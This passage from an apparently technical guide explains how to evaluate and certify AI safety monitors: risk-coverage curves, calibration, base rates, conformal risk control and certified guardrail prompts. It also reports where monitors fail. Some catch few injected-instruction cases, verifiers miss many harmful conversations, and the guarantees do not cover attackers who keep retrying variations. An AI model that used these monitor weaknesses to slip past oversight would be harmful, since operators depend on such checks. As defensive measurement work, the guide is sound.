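The changes in rank can look larger than they are. On BREEDS, a collection of photographs, one score fell from fourth place to ninth when AUGRC replaced AURC, but the AUGRC values in those two places were 0.00686 and 0.00698, a difference of about one unreviewed error in 8,000 cases. Another score rose from seventh to second, mostly because the researchers had also used each metric to choose the training settings. With the same settings under both metrics, that score came first by AURC and second by AUGRC.

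Like some of the measures in the previous section, AUGRC can favour the program that releases everything when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, that program gets 0.0005 if it gives every case the same confidence. A monitor with an accuracy of 98% and an AUROC_f of 0.9 gets 0.0022 and looks more than four times worse, however many harmful cases it catches. This happens because a miss and a false alarm count equally. Generalised risk can use any loss in place of a simple error, so an evaluator can assign a larger loss to misses.

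### When only a few operating points matter

An operator runs a monitor at one setting, or perhaps a few. If reviewers can handle at most 100,000 of the million daily exchanges, coverage must be at least 90%. A's coverage of 98% meets that requirement, but B's 79.9% does not. Any area computed over the full range of coverage gives nine tenths of its weight to settings this operator cannot use.

Traub and colleagues accept that some coverage ranges may be irrelevant to a given application and suggest a partial AUGRC, which averages generalised risk over a chosen range. Restricting the range changes what counts as a good value. With 90% accuracy, the full-range AUGRC is 0.005 for a perfect ranking and 0.05 for a random one. Averaged over 90 to 100% coverage only, the same rankings give 0.05 and 0.095. Even a perfect ranking only roughly halves the unreviewed errors on average over this range,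 because the monitor can escalate at most 10% of cases.

The area under the full risk-coverage curve is useful for comparing methods in research, because people who develop confidence scores don't know where others will set the thresholds. A score tuned to one setting may do badly when the review team shrinks or traffic doubles. An operator who already knows the size of the review team should instead compare monitors at the coverages that team can support. The operator should choose this range before seeing the results, because curves often cross and the choice of range can then determine which monitor looks better.

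Faulkner and colleagues tested selectors that predict whether a monitor's verdict is correct, and they warn against choosing one by AURC alone. An operator needs to know what share of decisions a selector can accept at a given error rate, and AURC can be a poor guide to that. The selector limited to scrambled fingerprints of prompts cut AURC by 18% to 35% relative to no ranking, but at a 10% error rate it could accept at most 14.4% of any monitor's decisions. The best selectors cut AURC from between 0.33 and 0.44 to between 0.17 and 0.22. They could accept 24% to 36% of decisions at a 10% error rate, and 37.5% to 52% at 15%.

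### Curves for real monitors

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, drew risk-coverage curves for language models acting as content moderators. The test combines seven public benchmarks on subjects such as hate speech, attempts to evade safety rules and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and asked every model to choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the option it chose. These are the results for the six general-purpose models:

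| Model | Error at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% | AURC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.048 (0.038–0.060) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.082 (0.068–0.097) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 0.096 (0.079–0.116) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 0.137 (0.116–0.159) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 0.246 (0.217–0.276) |
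| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 0.300 (0.268–0.331) |

Deferring the less confident half of the items cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the remaining items by two thirds, from 0.136 to 0.044. The same policy reduced OLMo-2-7B's error rate only from 0.322 to 0.247. Reviewers of the deferred half would see about 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and 62% of OLMo-2-7B's, compared with 50% if the half were chosen at random. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in error rate by three percentage points when they decide everything but have the same error rate at 50% coverage, so an operator who can review half the traffic has no reason on this evidence to prefer either.

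Hu also tested four dedicated safety monitors, excluding a moral-judgement benchmark they were not built for. WildGuard had an AURC of 0.069 and ShieldGemma 0.174, compared with an average of 0.140 for the general-purpose models. A model trained for moderation therefore doesn't always rank its errors better than a general-purpose one. Some benchmarks overlap with the training data of WildGuard and Aegis, another of the four, which may make their results look better than they should.

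All these results depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma-2-9B's miss rate on moral judgements rose from 6% to 46%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) reworded a safety question in 15 ways without changing the task. The harm score for the same input typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reports should therefore give the exact prompt with each curve.

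Na's results for ResponseGuard show why it helps to break results down by input type. When the monitor referred the less confident half of its cases, its error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for cases with images. The image decisions it kept were therefore wrong about twice as often as the text decisions it kept. Average confidence was lower on images (0.835 against 0.895), and the low-confidence cases were concentrated there. Operators whose users send many images would get a longer review queue and more unreviewed errors than they would expect from the overall curve.

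### Calibration and ranking

A monitor's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping verdicts with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the verdicts, so a monitor can have a good curve and a high calibration error, or the reverse.

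Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, shows the difference. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of "flag" to its probability of "do not flag". The harm score is σ(z), where σ is the function from the first section. Temperature scaling replaces it with σ(z/T), where T is a positive number chosen using labelled data. The verdict depends on the sign of z, and dividing by T doesn't change that sign. Confidence is σ(|z|/T), which rises with |z| for any T, so ranking the cases by confidence also gives the same order.

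For example, cases with logits z = 6 and z = 3 have harm scores of 0.998 and 0.953. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 6 lowers the scores to 0.731 and 0.622, but both cases are still flagged, and the first still has the higher confidence.

In Hu's tests, every general-purpose model was overconfident, and the best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the risk-coverage curves.

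An operator can still notice a difference, because fixed thresholds select different cases after scaling. With an upper threshold of 0.9, the monitor would block both example cases before scaling and escalate both afterwards. Scaling moves the operating point along the curve, so anyone who recalibrates a monitor needs to set its thresholds again.

Good calibration does not imply good ranking. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six models in Hu's table (0.127) and the second-highest AURC. A clearer example is Weng and colleagues' program that assigns every input a harm score of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in their training data. On a test set where 38.1% of inputs were unsafe, its calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.109 for real scores averaged over seven models and 15 prompts. The program is useless for deciding which inputs to escalate because it gives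 them all the same score.

Ranking can also improve while calibration gets worse. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared one image model with the average of two on 917 images of cervical cells. Averaging halved AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, but raised calibration error from 0.025 to 0.034. They suggest that averaging hurts calibration by pulling confidence towards the middle of the range, but also suppresses confident mistakes that only one model makes.

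ResponseGuard's lower error rate on the cases it kept is therefore evidence that its scores rank cases well. Na instead writes that the monitor knows when it is unsure because its scores are calibrated, but badly calibrated scores in the same order would have produced the same error rate. Fitting one temperature lowered the calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5% without changing which cases were in the less confident half. Faulkner and colleagues correctly separate ranking from calibration. Their selectors had calibration errors of at least 0.2 on unfamiliar datasets, so they recommend using the scores to rank decisions and not to estimate a monitor's accuracy in production.

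Calibration still matters when someone uses the score as a probability, as in the expected-loss calculation in the first section. Temperature scaling usually preserves order, but scaling two models separately and then averaging them can change it, as Albzour and Lam note, and so can using a different temperature for each type of input.

### From a balanced benchmark to real traffic

Safety benchmarks often contain as many harmful cases as benign ones, which makes curves drawn from them misleading for an operator whose traffic is almost all benign. Redrawing a curve for a realistic base rate requires four figures at each threshold setting:

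- c_h, the share of harmful cases that the monitor decides
- m, the share of harmful cases that it releases
- c_b, the share of benign cases that it decides
- f, the share of benign cases that it blocks

If π is the base rate in live traffic, then

coverage = π × c_h + (1 − π) × c_b

selective risk = (π × m + (1 − π) × f) / coverage.

For monitor A, the four figures are 60%, 10%, 98% and 0.01%. If A and B had the same rates on a balanced benchmark as in live traffic, their results would look like this:

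| Measure | A, balanced | A, live (0.1% harmful) | B, balanced | B, live (0.1% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 79% | 98.0% | 45% | 79.9% |
| Selective risk | 6.3% | 0.02% | 0.56% | 0.002% |
| Miss rate, monitor alone | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Selective risk changes by a factor of about 300 although neither monitor has changed. The miss rate stays the same because its denominator contains only harmful cases. A more useful curve for a safety monitor therefore plots the miss rate against coverage at the realistic base rate. A is at (98.0%, 10%) and B is at (79.9%, 0.5%). Testing A at more cautious thresholds would answer the question at the start of this section. If A missed less than 0.5% of harmful exchanges at 79.9% coverage, it would be the better choice at that coverage, provided its false alarms were no worse.

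Software that expects a list of cases can produce the same result with weights. Weighting each harmful case by 0.002 and each benign case by 1.998 makes a balanced benchmark match traffic with a base rate of 0.1%.

A reweighted estimate can still be imprecise if it rests on few test items. Safety-Flag has about 700 benign items, so in the running example each would represent about 1,400 benign exchanges a day, and one surprising verdict would noticeably shift the estimated queue. Reweighting also assumes that the test cases in each class resemble those in traffic. Benchmarks often contain benign prompts written to look dangerous, so they probably overstate how often ordinary requests cause false alarms and escalations.

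The base rate can change which monitor looks best. Hu compares models that decide every case by their weighted error, (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where π is the base rate of harmful items, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items and raises false alarms on 10% of benign ones, while Qwen2.5-32B misses 9% and raises false alarms on 19%. Qwen2.5-32B is clearly better on balanced data when both errors count equally. At a base rate of 0.1%, OLMo-2-7B has the lower weighted error until a miss counts about 190 times as much as a false alarm. That is a good reason to plot misses separately, since weighted error can favor a monitor that misses more than half of harmful items.

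Hu's published error rates at 80% and 50% coverage combine both classes, so they can't be redrawn from the table above. They can be redrawn from the verdicts and confidences that Hu has also released for every model on each item.

### Pooled curves and curves for each group

When a test combines several datasets, the evaluator can pool the cases into one curve or draw a separate curve for each dataset. A pooled curve shows risk and coverage when one threshold applies to every case and the datasets are mixed in the test's proportions, which may be accidental. Faulkner and colleagues pooled 13 datasets and capped each at 6,000 cases. Seven reached the cap and supply about 90% of the cases, so the other six barely affect the curve.

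A pooled curve can also improve simply because a monitor is less confident on one difficult dataset. Deferring that whole dataset lowers the risk even if the monitor's confidence doesn't separate correct from incorrect decisions within any dataset. Hu checked for this by deferring the less confident half of each benchmark separately. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate at 50% coverage was 0.049, compared with 0.044 on the pooled curve, so most of its gain came from ranking items within benchmarks.

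For OLMo-2-7B, separate deferral lowered the error rate from 0.247 to 0.193. This model missed 94% of the harmful items in the BeaverTails benchmark and was far too confident there. A single threshold for everything probably kept too many of those wrong verdicts. If an operator can recognise such traffic in advance, a separate threshold for it may help more than a better confidence score.

Differences between groups of people or types of content can be more serious. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. One of them, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, which the researchers also divided by whether the comment mentions Christianity. On all five, average accuracy rose as coverage fell. For the group on which each model was least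 accurate, the results were much less encouraging:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.
- On CivilComments and two other datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

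Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the confidence of a verdict, made negative if the verdict is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 69% of the group, and on 82% of the cases where its confidence is at least 1. If the mean is −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric distributions that meet a further condition on their shape.

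Harmful cases are also a group, and OLMo-2-7B is right on only 46% of them. If its margins have a similar shape, deferring its least confident verdicts would raise its miss rate on the harmful cases it still decides. Deferral can raise the miss rate even when group accuracy is above 50%. Toure and Stephens' retina model would have caught most of the critical images if it had decided them all, but deferring by confidence still raised its miss rate.

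An average curve cannot show any of this. To demonstrate why, Jones and colleagues compared each real classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of correct and wrong decisions at every coverage but spreads its abstentions evenly, without regard to group. The two have identical average curves, but the real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst group. Training the models to be about equally accurate on all groups before any abstention largely solved the problem, but it required group labels during training. Hu does not break down the results by group or dialect, so they don't show whether the moderators in Safety-Flag have the same problem.

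### Intervals and conventions

The left end of a curve is estimated from very few cases. With Safety-Flag's 1,400 or so items, 1% coverage means 14 verdicts, and a single error moves selective risk by seven percentage points. At 50% coverage, Qwen2.5-32B made about 31 errors on 700 items, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 6%. Such an interval assumes a fixed coverage. Choosing a threshold because its measured risk looks low introduces a further error, which the methods in the next section address.

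Hu's intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeats two steps 2,000 times: draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. To compare two monitors, an evaluator should draw the same items for both each time and calculate the interval for the difference. The overlap between the separate AURC intervals for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B doesn't show that the models are equally good, because both may do badly on the same items.

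Published areas are also hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. For the ten requests, the average of the ten selective risks is 0.166. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines AURC as an integral from 0 to 1 and approximates it by joining the points with straight lines, which gives 0.151 if the risk at zero coverage is set to zero. Albzour and Lam also join the points but divide by the width of the range they cover, which gives 0.168. Stopping at 70% coverage and averaging the first seven values gives 0.093. These gaps mostly shrink in large tests, except for the one from stopping early.

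Albzour and Lam divided their data into five parts and tested on each in turn. The single model's AURC was 0.0045 when they averaged over the parts and 0.0072 when they pooled all the predictions. The two figures differ partly because each part had its own temperature. They report both and say which one their statistical test uses.

Some researchers adjust AURC for accuracy to isolate the quality of the ranking. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which places every error below every correct verdict. The monitor makes three errors on the ten requests, so the perfect value is 0.065 and the excess is 0.101. However, Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that the excess still depends on accuracy.

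An AURC can be hard to check if the paper doesn't state the range of coverage used to calculate it. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a finding that a yes-or-no flag predicts whether a language model's reasoning is correct better than all the simple alternatives. The original paper gave the same AURC, 0.311, for the flag and for a count that ranks cases more finely, although a full curve would normally separate the two. It did not state the coverage range. The reproduction therefore calculated the area both over the full range and up to 73.7% coverage, averaging over 50 random ways of breaking ties. The flag did not beat all the simple alternatives in either calculation.

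## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

An operator who chooses a point on a risk-coverage curve for its low measured error rate will often see a higher rate in use, partly because of chance. For example, a monitor that misses 10% of harmful cases has a 12% chance of missing none in a test with only 20 harmful cases. Choosing among many thresholds makes this worse, because the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable is often one that did unusually well on that sample.

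Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured the effect on GPT-4 when it predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. They used 500 labelled examples to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which GPT-4 disagreed with people on fewer than 10% of its decisions, then checked that threshold on other examples from the same dataset. Agreement reached the intended 90% in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

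The four procedures below allow for this error when choosing thresholds. Each uses a calibration set, meaning labelled cases not used to train or test the monitor. Each also assumes at least that calibration and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Traffic that changes over time can break this assumption.

### Split conformal prediction

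Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. The inputs are a trained monitor, n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set out the standard steps:

1. For each calibration case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the monitor gives to the true label. A high score means that the monitor found the truth surprising.
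2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, include every label whose score is at most q.

The ten invented requests from the first section can serve as a small calibration set. A benign request with harm score p gets a surprise score of p, and a harmful one gets 1 − p. In increasing order, the ten surprise scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.29, 0.44, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92.

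With α at 20%, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so q is 0.85. A new request's set includes "benign" if p is at most 0.85 and "harmful" if p is at least 0.15. Requests below 0.15 therefore get only the label "benign" and those above 0.85 only "harmful". Those in between get both. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the usual way to act on such sets, which is to decide automatically when the set has one label and escalate when it has two or more. For a safety monitor, this gives a release threshold and a block threshold:

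| Allowed error rate α | Position k | q | Release | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7 | 0.44 | p ≤ 0.44 | between | p ≥ 0.56 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.85 | p < 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.85 | p > 0.85 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.92 | p < 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.92 | p > 0.92 |
| 5% | 11 | none | never | always | never |

At 40%, requests between 0.44 and 0.56 get an empty set because neither label fits well enough. The designer has to decide what happens to them, and escalation is the sensible choice. At 5%, the rule requires an eleventh score, but there are only ten, so every set contains both labels and the monitor escalates everything. This still satisfies the guarantee. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, warns that sets containing every label are valid but useless.

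The guarantee is that the prediction set for a new case contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal coverage is the share of cases whose sets contain the true label. It differs from coverage, which is the share of cases the monitor decides. A monitor that escalates every case has a conformal coverage of 100% and a coverage of zero.

The guarantee indirectly limits automatic errors. An automatic decision is wrong only when the prediction set leaves out the true label, so generalised risk is at most α. Selective risk can be higher, up to α divided by coverage. If α is 20% and the monitor decides half of all cases, up to 40% of its decisions could be wrong.

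The guarantee also covers harmful and harmless cases together, so when harm is rare, a monitor can meet it while releasing every harmful case. Calibrating on harmful cases alone fixes this. The three harmful requests above have surprise scores of 0.01, 0.29 and 0.85. With α at 25%, k is 3 and q is 0.85, so the monitor may release only requests with a harm score below 0.15. Its miss rate is then at most 25% on average.

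"On average" includes an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. With ten calibration cases and α at 20%, the true rate at which prediction sets leave out the right label averages 18% if scores never tie. But for 38% of possible calibration sets, that rate is above 20%. An operator has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it is one of those.

### Conformal risk control

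Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea from missing labels to other losses. Their method needs a loss for each case, with a known maximum B, and a setting λ that makes the monitor more cautious as it increases. The loss on a case must never rise as λ rises. If L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the maximum possible loss, assigned to the next case because its actual loss is unknown. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so this worst-case assumption guarantees that its expected loss is at most α, again averaged over calibration sets. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise.

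To bound the miss rate, an operator can take 100 harmful exchanges and assign a loss of 1 to each one the monitor releases. With α at 5%, the condition is (misses + 1) / 101 ≤ 0.05, which allows four misses. Requiring only that the sample's miss rate be at most 5% would allow five. The loss could also reflect severity, with 1 for releasing instructions for a weapon and 0.1 for releasing an insult, but the result would no longer be a miss rate.

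Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut. The loss was the share of each growth's pixels that the model missed, and the target was 10%. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were spread roughly evenly around that average, the measured loss exceeded 10% in over 40% of the splits, which the guarantee permits because it applies only to the average loss.

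Selective risk does not meet the requirement that loss never rises with caution, since it rose and fell as the monitor accepted more cases in the ten-request example. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that fail this requirement, the method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This makes the monitor more cautious than necessary unless the loss is nearly monotone.

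Two later papers relax the requirement. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the risk is at most α plus an excess. Comparing a finer grid of settings requires more calibration cases to keep that excess small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that risk is controlled whenever the selection rule is stable, meaning roughly that one more case barely changes its result.

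### Upper confidence bounds

An operator who must defend one particular threshold needs a guarantee that applies to the calibration set actually used. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) provides one. In addition to α, the operator chooses a failure probability δ, such as 5%. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the true risk for each setting, then chooses the least cautious setting whose bound is at most α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk at the chosen setting is at most α. This method also requires the risk to fall steadily as the setting becomes more cautious.

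When each case either is or isn't an error, the exact binomial bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is at least δ. Four misses in 100 harmful cases give a 95% upper bound of 8.9%, so a threshold that conformal risk control accepts at a 5% target fails under the exact bound. To meet that target with the exact bound, a threshold can have at most one miss in 100, which gives a bound of 4.7%.

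*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied an equivalent rule to probes that monitor a language-model agent. With 100 benign calibration cases from AgentDojo, the rule allowed one false alarm at a 5% limit and four at a 10% limit. The guarantee does not limit misses, and the 5% threshold caught only 2 of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instructions.

Gao also points out that exchangeability is too weak an assumption for this kind of guarantee. The calibration cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, so ten attempts at the same task, for example, do not count as ten cases.

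The confidence level describes how often the procedure produces a valid threshold over many calibrations. An operator who recalibrates every week with δ at 5% could end up with two or three invalid thresholds a year without knowing which ones.

### The smallest useful calibration set

The best possible result on n calibration cases is no errors. If the true error rate were α, the chance of this result would be (1 − α)^n. To certify a rate of α with confidence 1 − δ, that chance must be no more than δ:

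(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, so n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

Both logarithms are negative, so the inequality changes direction. With α and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases. If the monitor makes one error, the operator needs 93. Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. With no errors, its condition reduces to 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

| Error rate to guarantee | Least cases, average guarantee | Least cases, 95% confidence |
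|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Only harmful cases count towards these totals when the guarantee is on misses, and only benign cases when it is on false alarms. In the running example, where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 59,000 exchanges to contain 59 harmful ones. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% would take about three million exchanges, or three days of traffic, and someone would have to label all of them.

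Benign cases can also be scarce, particularly in tests of agents, where each case is a whole task. One of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software through a web browser, had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration. A 10% limit requires at least 29, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly declines to report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

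The formula gives the minimum number of cases, and a good monitor can easily fail a test of that size. Monitor B misses 0.5% of harmful exchanges. If its operator tried to certify a miss rate of 1% using 299 harmful exchanges, B would have to catch all of them, and it has a 22% chance of doing so.

### Bounding selective risk by testing in sequence

Selective risk needs different treatment because it can rise or fall as the threshold increases. One solution is to run a separate hypothesis test for each threshold. The operator calculates an upper bound on selective risk from the accepted calibration cases and certifies the threshold if the bound is below α. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance, so the procedure has to control the probability of certifying any bad threshold.

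Fixed-sequence testing, one of the methods in *Learn then Test* (2021), does this by deciding the order of the tests in advance. The operator starts with the most cautious threshold, tests each one at the full failure probability δ, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why this works. The procedure can only certify a threshold whose true risk is above α if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ, regardless of how many thresholds come later.

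Suppose an operator has 400 labelled cases, with a target selective risk of 10% and δ at 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Cases accepted | Errors | Observed selective risk | 90% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 8.6% | pass |
| 0.80 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% | fail, stop |
| 0.70 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 9.3% | not tested |

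The operator uses the threshold of 0.90, which covers 30% of the calibration cases. The threshold of 0.70 would have passed on its own, but the procedure stops before testing it. The Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the four tests, would have certified none of the thresholds, because each bound would then need 97.5% confidence.

With these targets, a threshold must accept at least 22 calibration cases to pass, even if the monitor makes no errors on them. An operator who starts testing at a threshold that accepts only five cases will therefore fail the first test and certify no threshold.

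*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) bounds the same quantity with a binary search. The method sorts the calibration cases by confidence, tests the middle case's confidence as a threshold, and moves to a higher or lower threshold depending on the result. It takes about log₂(m) steps for m cases and divides δ equally among the steps. With about 5,000 images, this means 13 tests, each at δ/13. Unlike fixed-sequence testing, the method can continue past a threshold that fails by chance, but it needs stronger evidence at each step.

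They tested it on an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1% and δ set to 0.1%, the classifier accepted 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. For all six targets, from 1% to 6%, the error rate on accepted new images stayed below the certified bound.

### A cascade of judges with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing to get a guarantee for a cascade of language model judges, in which each judge passes its low-confidence cases to a stronger one. The cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and abstained if GPT-4's confidence was also too low. They calibrated each judge only on the cases that earlier judges had passed on, and gave each judge a third of δ. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the target if all three rates do.

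On the summaries, with 500 calibration cases and δ at 10%, the cascade met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of runs, at 55.7% coverage. When GPT-4 judged every pair without abstaining, it never met the target. GPT-4 with the untested threshold described at the start of this section had 57.7% coverage, so the guarantee appears to reduce coverage only slightly here, although the two systems also use different models. On conversations between people and chatbots, the cascade met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, at 63.2% coverage.

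Coverage depends heavily on the confidence score, because a poor score would leave the guarantee valid but make the cascade abstain more. Jung and colleagues found that the models' own probabilities greatly overstated how often people would agree with their verdicts. They instead showed each model examples of five different people's choices, asked it to predict each person's preference, and averaged the results. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and made its confidence scores better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

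Jung and colleagues count every disagreement equally, which is reasonable when neither summary is dangerous. A safety monitor needs a guarantee on its miss rate instead, calibrated on harmful cases, because the program that releases everything in the running example would satisfy a 1% guarantee on selective risk.

### Monitors that check output as it appears

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control and upper confidence bounds to monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. After each step, a separate verifier model scores the safety of the output so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Because one low score flags the whole output, even a small chance of a false alarm at each step can add up over a long answer. Schirmer and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on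 whole outputs.

They tested three kinds of material:

- MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where an unsafe output is a wrong solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%.
- FineHarm, a set of single replies, with a verifier trained to detect harm word by word.
- Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers over several turns. Llama Guard supplied the scores.

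Both methods kept false alarms within their guarantees on all three, but detection varied much more. At its best, the monitor caught nearly all harmful replies in FineHarm but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in the red-teaming data. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifiers, since only the one for FineHarm was trained for the task. Choosing a good threshold through calibration doesn't make a verifier's score more informative.

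The same problem appeared when they replaced the verifier for Mistral's mathematics with the probabilities that Mistral had already assigned to its own words. With false alarms limited to 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when it used the verifier and about half when it used the probabilities.

For MATH only, Schirmer and colleagues also reversed the guarantee, choosing the threshold to limit misses and calibrating it only on wrong solutions. Misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. They link the difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That share can't directly raise the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only over correct solutions. It may raise the rate indirectly, because fewer wrong solutions leave a smaller calibration sample, which requires a more cautious threshold. Claude's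 mistakes may also be harder to distinguish from correct work.

### Certifying a prompt instead of a threshold

Some monitors have no score to calibrate. A general language model given a written policy may return only "block" or "allow", and many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their answers. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies the prompt that contains the policy.

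The simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts using training data. It then uses separate malicious cases to calculate an exact upper bound on each prompt's miss rate, with δ/20 for each bound. Of the prompts whose bound is below the target, it selects the one that allows the most benign cases.

The other procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. This would normally invalidate the guarantee because the prompts could become fitted to the certification cases, so CRISP limits how much information about those cases reaches the rewriting process. If a prompt already looks too risky on the training data, CRISP rejects it without using the certification cases. Otherwise, it usually returns only a pass and the bound from the training data. If the certification cases contradict that bound, it returns a rounded estimate, and it ends the search after too many contradictions.

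Jawad and colleagues set δ at 10% and tested both procedures on detecting hidden or hostile instructions, using two datasets, two judge models and miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on new test cases. However, a tighter limit could mean allowing fewer benign cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on BIPIA, a set of documents with hidden instructions, CRISP's prompt allowed 86% of them at a 30% limit but only 58% at 10%.

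CPS did not certify any prompt in 4 of the 12 combinations, while CRISP always found a prompt. Two of the failures were at a 10% limit on the smaller dataset, which had only 149 malicious cases for certification. A prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still pass. The other two were on BIPIA, which had 903 malicious cases, so CPS more likely failed there because none of the 20 prompts was cautious enough.

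To check the guarantee, they repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA. At a 20% limit, it certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the limit, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee required success only 90% of the time, so CRISP was more cautious than necessary and probably blocked some benign cases. These limits are still loose for serious harms. A 10% limit would allow 20 times as many misses as monitor B makes. Jawad and colleagues also state that the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who keep trying variations until one gets through.

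### Stating a guarantee in one sentence

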